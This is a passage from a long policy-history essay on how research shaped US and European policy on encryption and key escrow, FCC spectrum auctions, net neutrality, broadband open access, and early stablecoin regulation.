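The government also controlled exports. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and for years the State Department allowed few exports with keys longer than 40 bits. Americans could use any encryption at home, but most companies did not want to make one version for them and a weaker one for everyone else. The export rules therefore also weakened encryption in products sold in the United States, which let officials influence the domestic market without asking Congress for a law.

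### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and officials worried that criminals would buy it. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use it, and in return the government promised to buy many of the devices. The Clinton administration announced the new design, the Clipper chip, in April 1993.

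A Clipper telephone encrypted each call with a temporary key. It also sent a copy of that key, encrypted with a second key that the government split between two agencies. To listen to a call, the police had to intercept it, identify the chip and obtain both halves of the second key. Private companies did not have to use Clipper, but they could export products that contained it.

Critics immediately asked why a criminal would buy a telephone that the government had said it could tap. Officials hoped that products with escrow would eventually displace those without it. Criminals might then use them because everyone else did.

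Matt Blaze was then starting his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA gave him samples of a related device for computers and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. Blaze found a weakness in the check that was meant to ensure the police received a usable copy of the key. Two people could use Clipper's strong encryption while sending a copy that was useless to the police. The flaw could make Clipper no more useful to the government than encryption already on the market, as The New York Times (1994) reported in a front-page story that June. The flaw did not let outsiders listen to calls.

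The government replied through NIST (1994) that Clipper still met its basic objective, and that no other technology offered both strong security and lawful wiretaps. This was partly fair, since most customers would never tamper with their telephones, but the people most likely to do so were the ones the police wanted to wiretap.

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the Clipper chip. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that Clipper would have failed anyway because it required an expensive chip for something that software could soon do at almost no cost. He had reason to claim more credit, so his account is fairly convincing. Officials continued to pursue escrow after his finding, this time in software, and by 1996 they were offering to relax the export rules for companies that adopted it.

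### A panel that could hear the secrets

In November 1993 Congress told the Defense Department to request an independent study from the National Research Council, which advises the government on behalf of the national academies. The council published the study, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, in 1996. The 16 panel members included a retired NSA official, a former attorney general, several computer executives and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of modern civilian cryptography. Kenneth Dam, the law professor who chaired the panel, wrote that the members had at first wondered whether they would be able to talk to one another.

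Officials who defended secret policies often told critics, in effect, that anyone who knew what the government knew would agree with the policies. To test this claim, 13 of the panel's members obtained security clearances and heard classified briefings. They concluded that the secrets mattered for particular operations but not for the general direction of policy. This may have been the panel's most useful finding, because outsiders could not have answered the officials' argument. Unlike RAND's basing study, the report was public from the start and had no classified annex.

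The National Research Council panel agreed on these main recommendations:

- Congress should not ban any form of encryption within the United States.
- The government should relax export controls gradually but keep some of them. Companies should be able to export 56-bit products easily, and stronger ones to approved customers who would hand over decrypted data on lawful request.
- The government should try escrow for its own communications but not push it on the public, because nobody had run it on a large scale or shown that it would solve the police's worst problems.
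- Investigators should get more money for new technical methods, and Congress should consider making it a crime to use encryption to commit a federal offence.

The panel accepted that encryption would seriously damage some investigations. It also pointed out that encryption prevents crime by protecting trade secrets, banks and power grids, so the dispute was not simply between privacy and the police.

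In December 1996, seven months after the report came out, the administration raised the general export limit to 56 bits. That matches the panel's number, but it is weak evidence of influence because the government's own encryption standard already used 56-bit keys. The administration also removed the limit for products with key recovery, so it was still using export rules to promote escrow, a policy the panel had advised against.

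### An argument against every design

In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, started from what the government wanted from any product instead of looking for flaws in a particular one. The government wanted access to calls as well as stored files, anywhere in the world, within two hours at any time of day, and without the user's knowledge.

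1. Customers do not need such a system. A company may want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee loses the original, but it can keep the spare itself. Hardly anyone needs to recover the key to a telephone call, because if the key fails, the telephones can agree on a new one.
2. The system would therefore exist mainly for the government. Someone would have to keep a large collection of secret keys and be ready to release them quickly. A corrupt employee could sell them, and a thief who broke in once might be able to read the messages of many customers.
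3. Escrow would remove an existing protection. Telephones can destroy the key when a call ends, so that nobody can decrypt a recording later. This property is known as forward secrecy, and it disappears if someone has to keep the key for the police.
4. The scale would be enormous. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and the authors expected 100 million internet users by 2000. For each request, the keyholder would have two hours to check the officer, the court order and the target, then send the right key securely.
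5. Safeguards would add to the cost. Splitting each key between two keyholders makes theft harder but at least doubles the keyholders' costs. The whole system could cost many billions of dollars.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) concluded that nobody knew how to build a secure key recovery system on the scale that government access would require. It cited the Clipper chip, in which the NSA had made mistakes despite being perhaps the most skilled cryptographic organisation in the world.

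| | Clipper flaw, 1994 | Expert panel, 1996 | Risks paper, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Experiments on a device | Hearings and classified briefings | Reasoning from the government's requirements |
| Target | One design | Export limits and the promotion of escrow | Any universal escrow system |
| Easiest official reply | Fix the design | Adopt part of the advice | Accept the risk, or ask for less |

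A better chip would have fixed the flaw Blaze found in 1994, but it would not have answered the 1997 argument against key escrow. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" made a strong case that escrow would be dangerous and expensive, but it did not estimate how often keys would leak, and it deliberately left aside the political and social questions. A reader who thought wiretaps were valuable enough could accept the whole argument and still want escrow.

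The eleven specialists also declined to endorse or condemn any bill, but campaigners were less reserved. On the day of publication, Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, sent a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts a summary saying that the experts had found the government's plan "risky and impractical" (Davidson 1997, *The Risks of Key Recovery*).

### Why the export rules changed

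The administration continued to promote key recovery for more than a year after the 1997 paper, then retreated in stages. In December 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products almost anywhere and stronger ones to banks, health organisations and online merchants in many countries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). On 16 September 1999 it announced that companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to seven countries that it considered sponsors of terrorism. These new rules took effect in January 2000. The government kept the technical reviews, some reporting and licences for certain sales to foreign governments, but it no longer asked for key recovery.

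At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), officials explained the change by talking about industry, foreign competitors and Congress. They did not mention either study. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that his department had written the first draft, needed secure networks itself and thought the old rules were too complicated. Hamre is a somewhat unreliable guide, because he also denied that the change was a relaxation, but he was right about the department's own needs. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999) reported that 95% of the department's communications used public circuits or commercial products.

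Foreign competition and free software had probably done the most to undermine the old export controls. A George Washington University study in June 1999 counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Anyone could also download 128-bit encryption software from the internet. Export controls work better on things that are hard to make and have to cross a border, which is one reason the United States later tried them on AI chips.

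Industry lobbying is the most obvious explanation for the timing. By 1999, five House committees had produced contradictory versions of a bill to loosen the controls, and a Senate committee had approved a similar bill. Vermeer gives legislation part of the credit for ending the controls, but neither bill went further (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Export Controls*, 2001). In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (1999), McCullagh doubted that the House bill could explain the reversal, because opponents could have blocked it in the Senate and President Clinton had threatened a veto. Still, a bill can put pressure on a president without passing, and Steinberg presented the new policy as a better alternative to the bills in Congress.

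The courts also threatened the controls. In May 1999 a federal court ruled the export restrictions unconstitutional. The government could have continued to defend them, but observers told the trade publication CIOL that Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were trying to act just before events that would have ended the rules anyway. Gore was also running for president and needed support from the technology industry.

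The government faced so many other pressures that it would probably have relaxed the export rules at about the same time without either study. Vermeer calls the 1996 report the beginning of the end for the old system. The timing fits, but it is hard to prove that the report caused the change. The final policy also went well beyond the panel's advice, which was to move gradually and keep tighter limits on strong products. One part of the 1999 package, a centre to help the police deal with encryption, resembles the panel's proposals for new technical methods, but Janet Reno, the attorney general, said industry had suggested the centre.

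Officials were silent about the 1997 findings, but the scientists later wrote in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that the findings had helped policymakers decide against mandatory access. Elsewhere, however, the report attributes the end of escrow to pressure from industry and resistance from the European Union, among other things. The 1997 paper most likely mattered because it gave companies and sympathetic legislators a technical objection to escrow that did not depend on distrust of the police or concern for profits.

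The change has lasted. But developers had built weak "export" settings into software to comply with the old rules, and attackers could still exploit some of those settings in 2015.

### The argument returns in 2015

In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones so that it could no longer unlock them for the police, and messaging companies were adopting end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient have the keys. James Comey, the director of the FBI, and David Cameron, the British prime minister, demanded government access to the encrypted data. In July 2015, all eleven of the 1997 authors and four others published *Keys Under Doormats*.

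This time they had no government design to examine, so they considered two examples, a worldwide messaging service and a locked smartphone. The old objections had grown stronger. Companies now widely used forward secrecy, and escrow would force them to abandon it. They also asked which governments would get access. If the United States could demand keys, so could China, and a company would have to decide whose warrants to obey.

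Critics of government access could also point to real failures. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, through a wiretapping feature built into Vodafone's equipment. When the NSA tested telephone switches that had government-mandated wiretapping features, it found security problems in every one. These cases show that the features created real security risks, but they do not settle whether those risks were worth accepting. Governments have continued to require wiretapping features in telephone networks.

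Abelson and colleagues urged legislators to reject any plan that lacked concrete technical requirements. This was reasonable and also clever, because the FBI then had to either publish a design that specialists could attack or ask Congress to require something nobody had described.

In October 2015, three months after the paper was published, Comey told a Senate committee that the Obama administration would not seek legislation for the time being. The decision was consistent with the paper, but it is especially hard to prove that research caused a government not to act, because there is no law or rule to compare with the research. Technology companies were also lobbying hard, and many people distrusted the NSA after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about its surveillance. In August 2015 Robert Litt, the chief lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, had written in an email later obtained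 by The Washington Post that Congress was hostile but that a terrorist attack might change that. The administration may therefore have been waiting for a better moment.

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock one attacker's iPhone, then dropped the case in March 2016 after finding another way in. Two senators drafted a bill to require access, but it never became law. By Kingdon's account, this should have been a policy window, because everyone understood the problem and officials were eager to act. But there was no remedy that enough specialists thought would work. The 2015 paper probably contributed to this by making it harder to present access as a simple engineering task, although Apple's public resistance mattered at least as much.

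### What investigators stand to lose

Investigators had a serious argument for access to encrypted messages. A judge can authorise the police to search a house or tap a telephone, but strong encryption can make the order useless. Reno gave the example of a kidnapped child, for whom a delay of hours could be fatal. She also admitted in 1999 that the new export policy would lead more criminals and terrorists to use encryption.

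The most alarming predictions were wrong. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps, and perhaps none, would be intelligible. Blaze found that in the latest annual wiretap figures available in 2011, investigators had encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 cases, and it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often get the messages from a suspect's computer instead.

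Those figures are now a poor guide because they date from before ordinary phones and messaging services used strong encryption by default. They also leave out locked phones, and wiretaps that the police never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful. Child abuse investigations also often start when a company finds illegal images in its customers' messages, which it cannot do if it cannot read them. Governments in Britain and the EU have relied heavily on this last argument.

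### Britain and the European Union

Scanning gave governments a way around part of the 1997 argument, because software on a phone could check each picture before encrypting it, and nobody would need to store a spare key. Many of the same scientists argued in a 2021 paper that such software could make mistakes and that a government could quietly expand the list of forbidden material.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had already given ministers the power to secretly order a company, with a senior judge's approval, to keep the ability to remove its own encryption. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator require companies to look for child abuse material, even in private messages. After Signal and WhatsApp threatened to leave Britain, a minister told Parliament that the regulator would use this power only when scanning was technically feasible. The government kept the power in the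 law, so the companies and scientists had won only a delay.

In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers instead of building a way in. That August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users. Pressure from Washington seems to have changed the order's scope more than any technical argument did. The secrecy of the orders also makes it hard for researchers to study the government's design and publish its faults, as they did with Clipper.

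In the EU, opponents had more chances to stop a proposal. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones, for child abuse material. Hundreds of scientists signed open letters against it, and in November 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The national governments could not agree for three years, because a large enough minority can block a law. In October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing the talks, gave up on compulsory scanning after Germany refused to support it. The governments agreed the next month on a version that leaves scanning voluntary, and then had to negotiate the final law with the Parliament. Time was short, because the temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning was due to expire in April 2026.

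## Spectrum auctions, net neutrality and open access at the US communications regulator

Three groups of researchers aimed their work at one American agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whereas opponents of weak encryption had to persuade several governments. The FCC licenses the use of radio frequencies and regulates telephone and internet networks. Five commissioners run it, at most three from the same party, and they have only the powers Congress gives them.

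Economists wanted the government to sell radio licences. Congress agreed in 1993, and the sales have since raised more than $200 billion. A law professor wanted internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The FCC adopted versions of that rule, repealed it and then restored it, and a court struck it down in January 2025. A Harvard study requested by the FCC found that customers did better where network owners had to share their lines with competitors, but the FCC did not follow it.

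### Coase's proposal

From 1927 the government gave radio licences away. When several applicants wanted the same licence, officials held hearings to decide who would best serve the "public interest".

In a 1959 article, the economist Ronald Coase argued that the government should sell licences to the highest bidder. Defenders of the hearings thought frequencies were unlike other goods because there were too few of them and stations could drown each other out. Coase replied that land and labour are scarce too, and markets allocate them (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011, *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*). He also thought that clear legal rights could deal with interference. If a taxi company's radio disturbed a television station, one could pay the other to use less power or transmit at different hours. Owners already sold their stations with the licences included,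 so the government was giving away something with a market price.

Coase credited the idea of auctioning spectrum to Leo Herzel, a law student who had proposed it in 1951 after reading a book on how a socialist economy might set prices (Hazlett, 1998, *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*).

The proposal was poorly received. When Coase testified at the FCC in 1959, the first question from a commissioner was, "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?" In 1962 RAND commissioned Coase and two other economists to work out the details, then suppressed their 200-page report after a warning about the politics. In 1977 two commissioners compared the chance of auctions happening to that of the Easter Bunny winning a horse race. RAND released the report in 1995, a year after the auctions began.

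Coase thought the opposition came from a simple failure to consider prices. Hazlett argues that politicians knew what they were doing, because a broadcaster that gets its licence free from the government is easier to influence. Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist who later led the work on auctions, saw little of this from the inside. In the Technology Policy Institute interview *Evan Kwerel on the Origins of Spectrum Auctions* (2022), he says broadcasters opposed auctions mainly because they did not want to pay. Hazlett's and Kwerel's explanations are both more convincing than Coase's, because many people, including President Jimmy Carter and the Commerce Department, proposed charging for licences between 1927 and 1992, and Congress considered the idea and turned it down.

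### Congress needs the money

Hearings became unworkable when the FCC had to award more than 1,400 licences for mobile telephones. Congress authorised lotteries in 1981 but still refused to allow auctions. Nearly 400,000 applications arrived, many from "telephone companies" that existed only on paper. Hazlett reports that applicants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the process.

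Kwerel and Felker (1985) made the case for auctions in an FCC staff paper while the lotteries were under way. They concluded that auctions would usually put licences in the same hands as hearings or lotteries, at a lower cost. Coase had wanted owners to decide how to use their frequencies, whereas Kwerel and Felker left the terms of the licences alone and compared only the ways of choosing who got them. That made their proposal much easier for an agency to adopt, but Congress was still hostile. In 1989 John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible for the FCC, introduced a bill with a section prohibiting auctions.

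Dingell changed sides in 1993. Mobile telephones had made frequencies far more valuable. A 1990 budget rule required Congress to find money for any new spending, and President Clinton had just taken office with plans to spend. On 10 August 1993 he signed a budget law that allowed auctions and gave the FCC a year to begin them.

The law also exempted the companies most likely to oppose it. Broadcasters did not have to bid for their licences, and existing licence holders did not have to bid to renew theirs.

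Kwerel, who had promoted auctions for a decade, told the Technology Policy Institute that economists' arguments about efficiency were not what persuaded Congress. He thought the change would have taken longer if the government had not needed money. His account is good evidence because he had every reason to give economists more credit. Kwerel and Rosston (2000), in *An Insider's View of FCC Spectrum Auctions*, also attributed the decision to the budget and the rising value of the frequencies. Coase's influence on the 1993 law was therefore conceptual. His work helped make auctions a familiar remedy, which Congress adopted 34 years later for its own reasons.

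### How to sell two licences at once

The economists had much more influence over how the FCC held the auctions. The FCC had never run one, and Kwerel had to design it. His 1985 paper had recommended selling related licences at the same time, but he did not know how to do that. In September 1993 the FCC proposed selling the licences one after another, with an option to bid for a whole group.

The proposal cited academic research on auctions, which telephone companies took as a sign that they should hire economists. Someone from the industry asked Kwerel who the FCC's economist was. The FCC had not started looking for one, but Kwerel replied that the matter was "under negotiation" and then began the search. He hired John McMillan on the advice of Preston McAfee, who was working for the mobile company AirTouch. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, hired Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson of Stanford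 University, who later shared a Nobel prize. Milgrom recalls in *Putting Auction Theory to Work* that he and Wilson had only a few weeks to prepare their recommendations.

McAfee proposed a version of what economists now call a simultaneous ascending auction, and Milgrom and Wilson independently proposed another. The FCC offers all the licences at once, and companies bid in rounds. They can raise the bid on any licence in each round, and they see the highest bids before the next round starts. Milgrom and Wilson added that bidding should stay open on every licence until no company is bidding on any of them.

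Suppose a mobile company wants licences for the East and the West of a country. Each licence is worth $10 million to it on its own, but the pair is worth $30 million because customers will pay more for a network that covers the whole country. These figures are invented, but they have the same proportions as an example in *The Greatest Auction in History*, by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie. One rival wants only the East and will pay up to $18 million. Another wants only the West, but nobody else knows how much it will pay.

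| | West's rival will pay up to $8 million | West's rival will pay up to $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| East sold first, company bids cautiously | Stops at $10 million and loses the East, although it valued the pair most | Stops at $10 million and loses nothing |
| East sold first, company bids boldly | Wins both for $26 million and gains $4 million | Pays $18 million for the East, cannot win the West and loses $8 million |
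| Both sold at once | Sees the West's price stop at $8 million, then wins the East for $18 million | Sees both prices pass $15 million and drops out with no loss |

The company has to guess which column it is in if the FCC sells the East first, but it can tell from the prices if the FCC sells both at once.

Under this design, every company would like to wait and see what the others bid, and if they all wait, nobody bids. Milgrom and Wilson therefore added an activity rule. In each round a company must hold the highest bid, or make a new one, on a set share of the licences it hopes to win. If the share is half, a company that wants 12 licences has to be active on at least six. In the first auctions the FCC raised the share from a third to two-thirds and then to 100%.

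The design does not remove all the risk. If the East's rival had stopped at $12 million, the company might have been left holding the East at that price after the West became too expensive, and lost $2 million. Letting companies bid for the pair as a package would avoid this, but would make the auction more complicated. Kwerel thought the simpler design offered perhaps 80% of the benefits.

### From proposal to auction

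Kwerel's superior did not want the FCC to be a "beta test site" for an untried method. Reed Hundt, the new chairman, had an aide ask Kwerel which design was best and ask the software contractor whether it would work. After two favourable answers, Hundt committed the agency to the plan. The FCC had economists at the California Institute of Technology test designs in experiments, and a student there worked out how to run the auction by hand if the software failed. Kwerel also chose a small first sale, of ten nationwide paging licences, so that a failure would not be a disaster.

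This was instrumental use because the FCC adopted a specific design from researchers within months. But much of what officials took from the researchers was expert judgement, as with the recombinant DNA guidelines. Milgrom (2020) says in *Auction Research Evolving* that nearly all earlier theory covered single items or items that could replace one another. He studied the properties of his own design after the FCC chose it.

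Most of the economists were working for companies that planned to bid. McAfee and colleagues write that the academics were generally unwilling to defend their clients' goals against the public interest, but McAfee was one of those academics. They give MCI as an exception, since it was the only major telephone company without frequencies and pushed hard for a single national licence. Having McMillan on its side and facing companies that wanted different things protected the FCC more than the academics' reluctance did.

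Kwerel believes the FCC would have held auctions without him, but would have sold licences one at a time, perhaps by sealed bids, as the government sold offshore oil and gas leases. He also expected the FCC to keep using the first auction design that worked. He seems to have been right, because the FCC resisted when he later tried to introduce bids for packages of licences.

The first auction began on 25 July 1994 and raised $617 million in 47 rounds. By March 1995 the FCC had sold 99 larger licences for mobile telephone services for $7 billion. Through 2008 it held 73 auctions and raised $52.6 billion, according to Hazlett and colleagues. By 2021 it had held 107 auctions and raised more than $200 billion. Other countries copied the design.

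Some of the early bids were worth less than they seemed. Congress had told the FCC to help small businesses, so the agency gave them discounts and low-interest loans, repayable in instalments over ten years. In the 1996 auction, these businesses bid more than twice what larger companies had paid a year earlier, and several then went bankrupt. The FCC stopped offering instalment payments in 1997.

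Hazlett and colleagues estimate that the auctions up to 2008 made the country about $17 billion better off, because every dollar from a licence replaced a dollar of tax, and taxes discourage useful activity. That estimate holds only if Congress taxed less than it otherwise would have, and it is little evidence about the particular auction design. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, points out that many auctions have gone badly, including some that leading economists helped to design. Milgrom himself writes that clever new designs are only occasionally among the main reasons an auction succeeds. The new design probably was one of the main reasons for success in selling many related licences.

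### Wu and net neutrality

In 2003 Tim Wu, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, published *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination*. He worried that internet providers would favour some uses of the internet over others. A cable company that also sells television, for instance, has a reason to slow down online video.

Wu examined the customer contracts of the ten largest American cable companies and six major telephone companies that sold broadband. Many banned customers from running a server, and some restricted home networks or the secure connections people use to work from home. He proposed that a provider should be free to manage its network but not to discriminate between lawful uses of the internet. If online games took up too much capacity, the provider could charge heavy users more or sell them a faster connection, but it could not block games.

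Wu argued mainly that a neutral network encourages innovation, because anyone with a new application can offer it to the whole internet without asking permission, and the best applications win. Christopher Yoo, another law professor, argued in 2005 that networks might compete better if they differed, with one designed for games and another for secure payments, for example. Who is right depends partly on how many networks a household can choose from. Most American homes had one or two, which made Yoo's alternative less promising.

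Wu and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Stanford, presented the idea to the FCC in a letter in August 2003. In February 2004 the FCC's Republican chairman, Michael Powell, asked companies to respect four "Internet freedoms", including the freedom to use any lawful application. In August 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement saying that consumers were entitled to reach lawful content, run the applications they wanted, connect harmless devices and benefit from competition.

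The statement's resemblance to Wu's proposal is weak evidence that he caused it, because the FCC had protected the right to connect devices to the telephone network since 1968, and Amazon, Microsoft and other companies were asking for similar protection. Even the later ban on "unreasonable discrimination" used language that had been in communications law since 1934. Wu's clearest contribution was to give the problem a name and a general principle. This conceptual use was unusually fast. By 2006 Congress was voting on net neutrality, although the House rejected it by 269 to 152.

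### Rules that changed with the majority

The FCC's difficulty was legal. American law distinguishes "telecommunications services", such as ordinary telephone calls, from "information services". Companies that provide telecommunications services must serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination, but the FCC has much less power over information services. Congress had never said clearly which kind broadband was. The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002 and telephone companies' broadband as one in 2005, giving up its strongest power over both. It made the second decision on the same day that it adopted its policy statement on what consumers were entitled to.

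| Date | What the FCC did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Stated four principles | In 2010 a court ruled that the FCC could not enforce them against Comcast, which had interfered with file sharing |
| December 2010 | Banned blocking and, for fixed connections, unreasonable discrimination | A court struck down both bans in January 2014 |
| February 2015 | Reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted stricter rules | A court upheld the rules in 2016 |
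| December 2017 | Returned broadband to the lighter category and repealed the rules | A court upheld most of the repeal in 2019 |
| April 2024 | Reclassified broadband again and restored the rules | A court suspended them in August 2024 and struck them down in January 2025 |

The FCC's net neutrality votes in 2010, 2015, 2017 and 2024 all split three to two along party lines. No study changed the minds of successive majorities, so research cannot explain the reversals. In 2015 the FCC was also responding to President Obama, who had publicly asked for strong rules three months earlier, and to nearly four million public comments. Wu continued to press for net neutrality as a White House adviser from 2021 to 2023. He worked on an executive order that encouraged the FCC to restore the rules, but the agency had no Democratic majority until September 2023.

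In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. On 2 January 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit applied that decision and concluded from its own reading of the law that broadband is an information service. The earlier reversals had left a future FCC free to change the classification, but this ruling makes that very hard without a new law. In August 2025 the advocacy groups that had defended the rules decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court because they did not trust the Court to decide the question.

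Congress came close to passing such a law, but the two chambers never approved the same measure. The Senate voted 52 to 47 in 2018 to cancel the repeal, but the House did not act. In 2019 the House passed a bill by 232 to 190, which the Senate did not take up. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and the courts let it stand.

Providers did not begin blocking websites on a large scale after the federal repeal took effect in 2018. This suggests that campaigners had exaggerated the immediate danger. It is weaker evidence that rules are unnecessary, since providers still faced state laws and the chance that the FCC would restore its rules.

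### The Berkman review

Open access is a more drastic remedy than net neutrality. It requires the owner of a network to lease its lines to competitors at regulated prices, so that several companies can sell internet service over the same wire. Wu considered open access in 2003 but preferred a rule against discrimination, which he thought dealt with the problem more directly.

In February 2009 Congress told the FCC to write a national broadband plan. That July the FCC asked Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society to review what other countries had done. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, led the work. The team published a draft in October and the final report, *Next Generation Connectivity*, in February 2010.

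It compared prices, speeds and subscriptions across rich countries, then traced how policy had developed in the most successful ones. The United States ranked near the middle. In most of the countries that did better, regulators had made the old telephone companies share their lines. The lowest prices and highest speeds were almost all in markets where new companies had entered by using those lines. In France, for example, the company Free first leased lines from the former state monopoly, sold cheap broadband over them and later built its own fibre network.

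AT&T, Verizon and the cable industry attacked the draft. They said the team had chosen its countries and studies selectively, and that Japan and South Korea had fast connections for other reasons, such as dense cities and government support. American cable companies already competed with telephone companies, which was much less common elsewhere. The industry also argued that nobody would build an expensive network if rivals could use it cheaply. The Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, claimed that the team's own statistical analysis, read correctly, showed that sharing reduced broadband use.

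The objection about other causes was a good one, because about thirty countries are too few for statistics to separate the effect of sharing from the effects of their other differences. But the same problem weakened the industry's claim that sharing deters investment. The case histories were better evidence because they showed new companies entering markets by leasing lines, though they could not prove that the same policy would work in the United States. The team answered its critics in the final report and kept its main conclusion.

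The FCC published its plan in March 2010. The plan did not recommend that telephone and cable companies open their home broadband networks to rivals. It promised only that the FCC would review its wholesale access rules, mainly to benefit business customers and mobile companies. A few days later, Benkler complained in The New York Times that the plan had avoided the most important lesson from abroad.

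Weiss's conditions for instrumental use help explain the result. The review answered a question the FCC had asked, and arrived while officials were still working on the plan, but its answer conflicted with strong interests. Following it would also have required the FCC to reverse itself. A 1996 law had made telephone companies share their local networks, and in 2003 and 2005 the FCC had removed most of the sharing duties that mattered for broadband. The industry's criticisms gave officials a respectable reason to set the review aside, but better statistics would probably not have changed the outcome. Even in 2015, when the FCC took its strongest powers over broadband, it promised not to make companies share their lines.

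### Why the results differed

Comparing proposals to one agency removes only some of the differences between cases. The decisions came years apart, under different commissioners, and Congress made the most important decision about auctions. Three cases are also too few to show how much each difference mattered.

| | Money for Congress | Legal basis | Companies that stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
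| Auctions | Billions of dollars | A specific law from 1993 | Mostly future applicants, because broadcasters were exempt |
| Net neutrality | None | The FCC's reading of older laws | Cable and telephone companies, with large internet companies on the other side |
| Open access | None | A 1996 law for telephone lines, weaker for cable | Cable and telephone companies, with few strong opponents |

The broadband plan gave timid advice on wholesale access, but it also proposed paying television stations to give up frequencies that the FCC could then sell to mobile companies. Congress, which needed money to pay for a tax cut, authorised this in a February 2012 law. The auction ended in 2017 and raised $19.8 billion, of which about $10 billion went to the stations and more than $7 billion to the Treasury. Both proposals came from the same agency in the same document, but the auction raised money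 and paid the companies that might have opposed it.

Auctions were more durable than net neutrality because they were set in law, so a new majority at the FCC could not abolish them. But Congress had given the agency its auction powers for limited periods, and in March 2023 it let them expire for the first time. It restored them in July 2025, again in a budget law that counted on the revenue. Open access shows that a law is not enough by itself, since the FCC already had some authority over telephone lines and chose not to use it.

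Cable and telephone companies fought both net neutrality and open access, so opposition from powerful companies does not fully explain the difference between the two either. Net neutrality had the support of Google, Netflix and millions of their users, while open access had lost its strongest supporters. In the 1990s AT&T and MCI, then mainly long-distance companies, had lobbied for the right to use local telephone companies' lines, but by early 2006 two of those local companies had bought AT&T and MCI.

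## Research on stablecoins and the US law of 2025

In July 2021 two American scholars warned that stablecoins could bring back the banking troubles of the nineteenth century, and urged the government to regulate stablecoin issuers as banks. In 2025 Congress passed the *GENIUS Act*, the first federal law on stablecoins. Its strict reserve rules address the danger the scholars described, but the law lets companies that are not banks issue stablecoins.

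### How a run starts

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer takes a dollar from a customer, creates a token and puts the dollar into a reserve of cash and investments. The customer can send the token to anyone over the internet, and its price should stay at a dollar as long as people trust the issuer to buy it back for one. In 2021 people mostly used stablecoins to trade less stable cryptocurrencies, such as bitcoin.

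Suppose an issuer has sold 100 tokens and its reserve falls from $100 to $95 because some of its investments lose value. If the holders shared the loss equally, they would lose five cents per token. But the issuer pays a full dollar per token to whoever asks first, so people who redeem early lose nothing and everyone else bears the loss.

| Tokens redeemed | Left in the reserve | Reserve per remaining token |
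|---|---|---|
| 0 | $95 | 95 cents |
| 50 | $45 | 90 cents |
| 80 | $15 | 75 cents |
| 90 | $5 | 50 cents |
| 95 | $0 | Nothing |

The last five holders get nothing, so everyone has a reason to redeem immediately.

A run can start even while the reserve is still worth $100. If everyone redeems on the same day, the issuer has to sell its investments in a hurry and might get only $90 for them. Ten holders would then get nothing, so anyone who expects the others to run has reason to run too. Governments prevent this at ordinary banks mainly by insuring deposits and by lending to sound banks so that they do not have to sell investments at a bad price, but stablecoin holders had neither protection.

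### Wildcat banks

Gary Gorton, an economist at Yale, and Jeffery Zhang, then a lawyer at the Federal Reserve, released "Taming Wildcat Stablecoins" on 17 July 2021. A column from NBC Boston suggests that people noticed it because Gorton had done much to explain the panic of 2008.

The paper compared stablecoins to private banknotes. In the mid-nineteenth century the US government printed no paper money and coins were scarce, so people paid with notes from hundreds of private banks. Merchants accepted notes from distant or doubtful banks only at a discount. Gorton and Zhang argued that money works well when people accept it at face value without asking questions. Private banknotes often did not work this way, and holders sometimes ran on the banks. Gorton and Zhang expected stablecoins to have the same problems.

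They recommended regulating stablecoin issuers as banks and having the Federal Reserve issue a digital dollar, according to FXStreet's *Stablecoins risky like ‘wildcat’ bank practices of 19th century* (2021). They also considered a milder option, requiring issuers to back every token with Treasury securities or money held at the Federal Reserve.

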